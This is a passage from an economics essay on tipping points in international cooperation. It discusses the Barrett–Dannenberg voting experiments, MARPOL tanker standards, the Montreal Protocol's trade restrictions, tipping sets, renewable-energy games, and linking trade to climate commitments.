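| Third | 4 of 20 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 9 of 20 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Ten groups never left the prisoner's dilemma, although contributions in that game fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the twentieth. Groups that had cooperated relatively well were the least likely to leave. Of the students whose groups never left, 82 per cent would have recommended the prisoner's dilemma to a new group. Some of them wished the new group more cooperative members, which suggests they blamed the people rather than the game. In the version they published in 2017, Barrett and Dannenberg also report that many groups kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma, and that those that eventually switched did better.

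People do not always keep voting for a prisoner's dilemma like this. In a 2013 experiment by Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster, only two of 20 groups still chose one after repeated votes. The alternative in that experiment also lowered the best possible payoff, but it made cooperating the better choice whatever the other player did, whereas voters in Magdeburg had to believe that the others would contribute too.

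The groups that switched might have done better because of who was in them. Barrett and Dannenberg addressed this by having 20 more groups play five rounds of each game before voting. Half began with the prisoner's dilemma and half with the costlier tipping game. Averaged over the two orders, about 77 per cent contributed in the tipping game and 41 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet players earned slightly less in the tipping game, 6.6 tokens a round compared with 7.1, because each contribution cost more and five of the groups failed to coordinate.

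Once these groups could vote, those that chose the tipping game earned about 8, the maximum possible in that game, while those that chose the prisoner's dilemma earned about 6. The five groups that had failed never chose the tipping game again.

The vote probably helped. If three players publicly vote for the costlier tipping game and then contribute, each of the other two gains by joining them. A group that has the game imposed on it gets no such signal of its members' intentions. But the groups that voted for the game had also mostly succeeded at it before, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the signal from that of experience. The experiment gives good reason to expect that a group which agrees on a tipping game will do well in it, but much less reason to expect the same of a group that did not choose it.

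### Tankers and the ozone layer

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and then flush the oily water into the sea. Governments tried for more than fifty years to limit these discharges. In the 1970s they turned to a design standard in the MARPOL treaty, which required tankers to keep ballast water separate from oil. Ports could refuse entry to tankers that did not comply.

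Suppose a tanker calls at ten ports, refitting it costs 4.5, and losing access to a port costs its owner 1. The owner refits if at least five ports ban tankers that haven't been refitted. A port loses less business from a ban when more tankers have been refitted. Bans therefore make refits more likely and vice versa, as happened with customers' cards and shops' terminals in Mexico.

Barrett and Dannenberg report that virtually all tankers now comply with the standard, and they present this as a case of tipping. They cite the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who found that discharge limits were cheaper in principle but hard to monitor, while the standard was expensive but easy to check. Easier monitoring could also explain the standard's success. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has separate tanks, but not whether it dumped oil last week, so compliance might have improved even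 if ports and shipowners had not encouraged each other.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out lost more of its market. The treaty began with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and every country had ratified it by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

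Countries could have joined one after another without influencing each other, for example because substitutes for CFCs were getting cheaper. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tried to separate influence from a shared trend by fitting a model to the dates on which countries ratified the protocol. In the model, membership becomes more valuable over time, and members can speed up or delay others' decisions. According to Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Wagner found that the trade restrictions made joining a strategic complement. This is the most direct evidence that the treaty worked by tipping, but because of the reflection problem, it relies on the model to tell the two explanations apart.

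The protocol had other advantages. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, emphasise that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had developed a technology that made a phase-out profitable for it, and that the agreement compensated poor countries for their costs. If good substitutes were already available, the treaty required little of its members. However, Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the protocol itself increased research and innovation on substitutes, which suggests that many were not ready. A treaty can therefore lower the cost of complying with it by encouraging such innovation.

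Governments first tried to address climate change by limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set national caps without an agreed way to enforce them. The United States did not ratify it, Canada withdrew, and Japan stayed out of its second phase. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this with the groups that played the prisoner's dilemma in their experiment.

Three treaties are not enough evidence that the kind of agreement made the difference. A few firms made most CFCs and a few kinds of product contained them, whereas nearly every part of an economy uses fossil fuels, so Kyoto's task was much harder. Nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had capped CFCs without restricting trade, or if they had begun on climate change with technology standards.

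### Starting a cascade among countries

Heal and Kunreuther argue that a climate agreement may not need every country's consent at the start. They look for a tipping set, the smallest group of countries whose joining would lead all the others to join.

In one example, each of ten countries gets 1 for every other member if it joins. Staying out gives the first country 0.91, the second 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. If nobody has joined yet, only the tenth country can start a cascade that brings in all the others. Once it joins, the first country does too because 1 is more than 0.91. The second then joins because 2 is more than 1.82, and so on until the ninth joins because 9 is more than 8.19.

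Heal and Kunreuther count everybody joining as an equilibrium here, but it is not one, because the tenth country gets 9 as a member and 9.1 outside, so it would leave. The ninth would then leave too, since it would get 8.19 outside and only 8 as a member, and the agreement would unravel until no members were left. Replacing 0.91 with 0.89 makes everybody joining an equilibrium, although the ninth country can then also start the cascade of countries joining. In both versions, the tenth country can bring in all the others but also has the most to gain from staying out, so the others might have to pay it to join.

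Whether climate agreements work like this depends on the costs, because Heal and Kunreuther assume that everyone enjoys the benefits of lower emissions equally, member or not. They prove that a tipping set exists under three conditions:

- joining gets cheaper as more countries join
- staying out has a cost that does not fall as more countries join
- once enough countries have joined, staying out costs the rest more than joining would.

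They give plausible reasons for the first two. Members can share the cost of developing new technology, and a country's industries lose less business when their foreign competitors face the same rules. Members might also put a carbon tariff on imports from outsiders.

The third condition is much harder to meet. Suppose the cost of joining falls from 8 for the first country to 3 for the last, while staying out never costs more than 2. Joining then becomes more attractive with each country that joins, so the countries' choices are complements, but no country joins.

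Heal and Kunreuther's main precedent, besides the ozone layer, is unleaded petrol. The United States moved first and bore the cost of finding a new additive and adapting engines. Japanese and European carmakers then had to make such engines for the American market. Italian petrol stations stocked unleaded fuel for German tourists years before Italy formally adopted it, so the change probably cost Italy little. One country's adoption can therefore reduce the cost for others, but the example is less informative about free riding, because much of the harm from leaded exhaust falls on the country whose cars produce it.

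The theory is also hard to test against events, because if a group of countries acts and others don't follow, one can always propose a larger tipping set. The European Union had adopted climate policies and not all other countries had followed, so Heal and Kunreuther concluded that the EU was not a tipping set by itself but might be one together with China.

### Does clean technology reinforce itself?

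A technology might encourage countries to contribute without tariffs. In Heijmans's climate game, each country that uses renewable energy improves the environment for every country and makes renewables cheaper for other users.

Suppose that ten countries each pay 4 for fossil energy, or 10 − 0.5n for renewables if n countries use them (these figures are also invented). Each country that uses renewables gives every country, itself included, an environmental benefit of 2.2. A country that switches alone pays 9.5 instead of 4 and receives a benefit of 2.2, so it loses 3.3 overall. If the other nine have already switched, it pays 5 instead of 4 for the same benefit, so it gains 1.2 overall. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which every country uses renewables and one in which none does.

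If all ten countries use renewables, each is better off by 21. But 19.8 of that is the environmental benefit from the other nine countries' use, which a country gets whether or not it switches itself. A country that thinks every number of other users from zero to nine is equally likely expects to lose 1.05 by switching. In a global game, where countries have slightly different private estimates of the environmental benefit, they would therefore all keep using fossil fuels.

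The outcome changes if renewables become cheaper or dearer by the same amount at every number of users:

| Change in the cost of renewables | Gain from switching alone | Gain if all nine others switch | Gain if every number of others is equally likely | Who switches in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dearer | −5.3 | −0.8 | −3.05 | Nobody |
| None | −3.3 | +1.2 | −1.05 | Nobody or everybody, with nobody safer |
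| 2 cheaper | −1.3 | +3.2 | +0.95 | Nobody or everybody, with everybody safer |
| 4 cheaper | +0.7 | +5.2 | +2.95 | Everybody |

An agreement on technology can help most in the middle two rows. If renewables are too expensive, each country prefers to free-ride even when all the others have switched. If they are cheap enough, countries switch without any agreement.

Solar power shows how adoption in some places can lower costs elsewhere. Heal and Kunreuther credit generous payments for clean electricity in Germany and Spain, and large new factories in China, with helping to cut the price of solar panels from $8 per watt to under $2 in the two years before their 2011 paper. Panels have become much cheaper since.

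However, a country that had bought no panels could also pay the lower price. When costs fall because of *past* purchases, a country may do best to wait while others bring the price down, as farmers may wait for their neighbours' trials of a new seed. Heijmans's model leaves out this incentive to wait, because a country's cost in the model depends on how many others are using renewables at the same time.

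Other network effects are mostly domestic. Within a country, more charging stations make electric cars more useful, and more electric cars make charging stations more profitable, but chargers in France do little for drivers in Japan. One government's policy therefore encourages another's mainly through prices and shared research, unless the agreement includes further measures.

### Making trade depend on the public good

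Trade restrictions are an obvious addition to an agreement, since a country can restrict trade with one partner and not others. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a "climate club" of countries with a common carbon price should put tariffs on imports from all other countries. He assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that this promise would be credible, because a country facing a tariff does better by imposing one in return.

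They therefore studied a game with retaliation. Five players face the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which contributing loses 3, and each also gains from trading freely with each of the other four. If the two issues are separate, everybody trades freely. If they are linked, contributors trade freely with one another, as do non-contributors, but tariffs wipe out the gains from trade between the two camps. The gain from contributing is then:

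| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3 with each partner | −15 | −9 | −3 | +3 | +9 |
| Trade worth 1 with each partner | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

Each additional contributor gives the other contributors a trading partner and takes one away from the non-contributors. The gain from contributing therefore rises by twice the value of trade with one partner. The public good does not affect this increase, because its benefits still reach everyone.

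If two of the other four contribute, a player has two trading partners either way, so contributing only lowers the player's payoff by 3. A player who thinks each of the others is as likely to contribute as not therefore does better by not contributing, however valuable trade is. With retaliation, nobody contributing is always the risk-dominant equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if trade with each partner is worth less than 0.75, because losing all four partners would then lower a player's payoff by less than contributing would.

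A treaty can remove most of the risk by taking effect only when enough countries have signed. If trade with each partner is worth 3, three signatories are enough, because each of the remaining two countries then gains by contributing. If it is worth 1, the treaty needs four. A country cannot lose by signing, since it has no obligations until the treaty takes effect. Once it does, every country has a reason to join.

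Barrett and Dannenberg compared this arrangement with one in which a single player's vote was enough to link the issues for the whole group. Each version had 20 groups, which played five rounds without linkage and then voted four times:

| | Groups linking after the first vote | Groups linking after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3, one player can link | 16 | 16 | 94% |
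| Trade worth 3, treaty | 10 | 19 | 99% |
| Trade worth 1, one player can link | 20 | 15 | 72% |
| Trade worth 1, treaty | 8 | 15 | 100% |

Groups linked the issues sooner when one player could decide, but they coordinated less reliably. Coordination failed 18 times under this rule, and after 15 of those failures the group either failed again or gave up on linkage. Players earned more with the treaty when trade was worth 1. When trade was worth 3, they earned about the same under both rules, because groups with the treaty spent longer without linkage.

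Contributions under the treaty were high partly because its rules required everyone who voted for it to contribute. The experiment tests whether enough players would sign, and many did not at first, even though they could not lose by signing. In further groups, a majority had to vote for linkage but did not have to contribute, and these groups did no better than those in which one player decided. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* that success requires a majority to vote for linkage and to be bound to contribute.

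In the experiment, trade was sure to remain free if the players left it alone, but real governments have no such guarantee. A failed attempt at linkage could start a trade war that outlasts it. Barrett and Dannenberg also leave open whether the gains from trade are large enough, compared with the cost of cutting emissions, for linkage to work on climate change.

Real trade deals provide some evidence. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, found that countries used more ozone-depleting substances, relative to their Montreal Protocol targets, after signing a regional trade agreement, but that provisions against these substances offset the increase. The provisions mainly kept countries from giving up reductions beyond what the protocol required, so this was a modest test of them. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman also associated freer trade with faster ratification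 of amendments to the protocol in a related 2022 presentation, *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*. Neither result shows that a threat of tariffs would persuade a reluctant country to accept a costly new obligation.

### The price of a standard

A limit on emissions lets each country find the cheapest way to meet it, while a required technology may cost more for the same result. In the Magdeburg experiment, everyone contributing would remain an equilibrium of the tipping game even if the technology added 4 to the cost of contributing, and each player would then get 6. But a player would gain by contributing only if all four others did too, and players in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 7.0 after the first vote and 5.5 after the last. A standard this expensive would therefore do better than a limit only after cooperation under the limit had largely collapsed.

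One standard also covers only part of the problem. A rule for tankers doesn't reduce oil pollution from other sources, and a rule for cars doesn't cut emissions from steelworks. Governments would need many agreements to cut greenhouse gases this way, and some sectors might have no technology with a suitable tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg accept that this piecemeal approach cannot reach the best possible outcome, but they think it could do better than limits that countries ignore.

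Agreeing on a common technology can also lock countries in to it even after a better one appears. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this risk because it restricted CFCs without prescribing a replacement, so firms could compete to find better substitutes. The pressure to join came from its trade restrictions and did not depend on every country using the same technology.

This is harder to copy for carbon dioxide. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a steel beam made with coal looks the same as one made with clean electricity. To tell them apart, the importing country needs reliable information about the factory, or a rule about which production methods count as clean. Such a rule is easier to enforce, but it brings back the danger of locking in the wrong technology.
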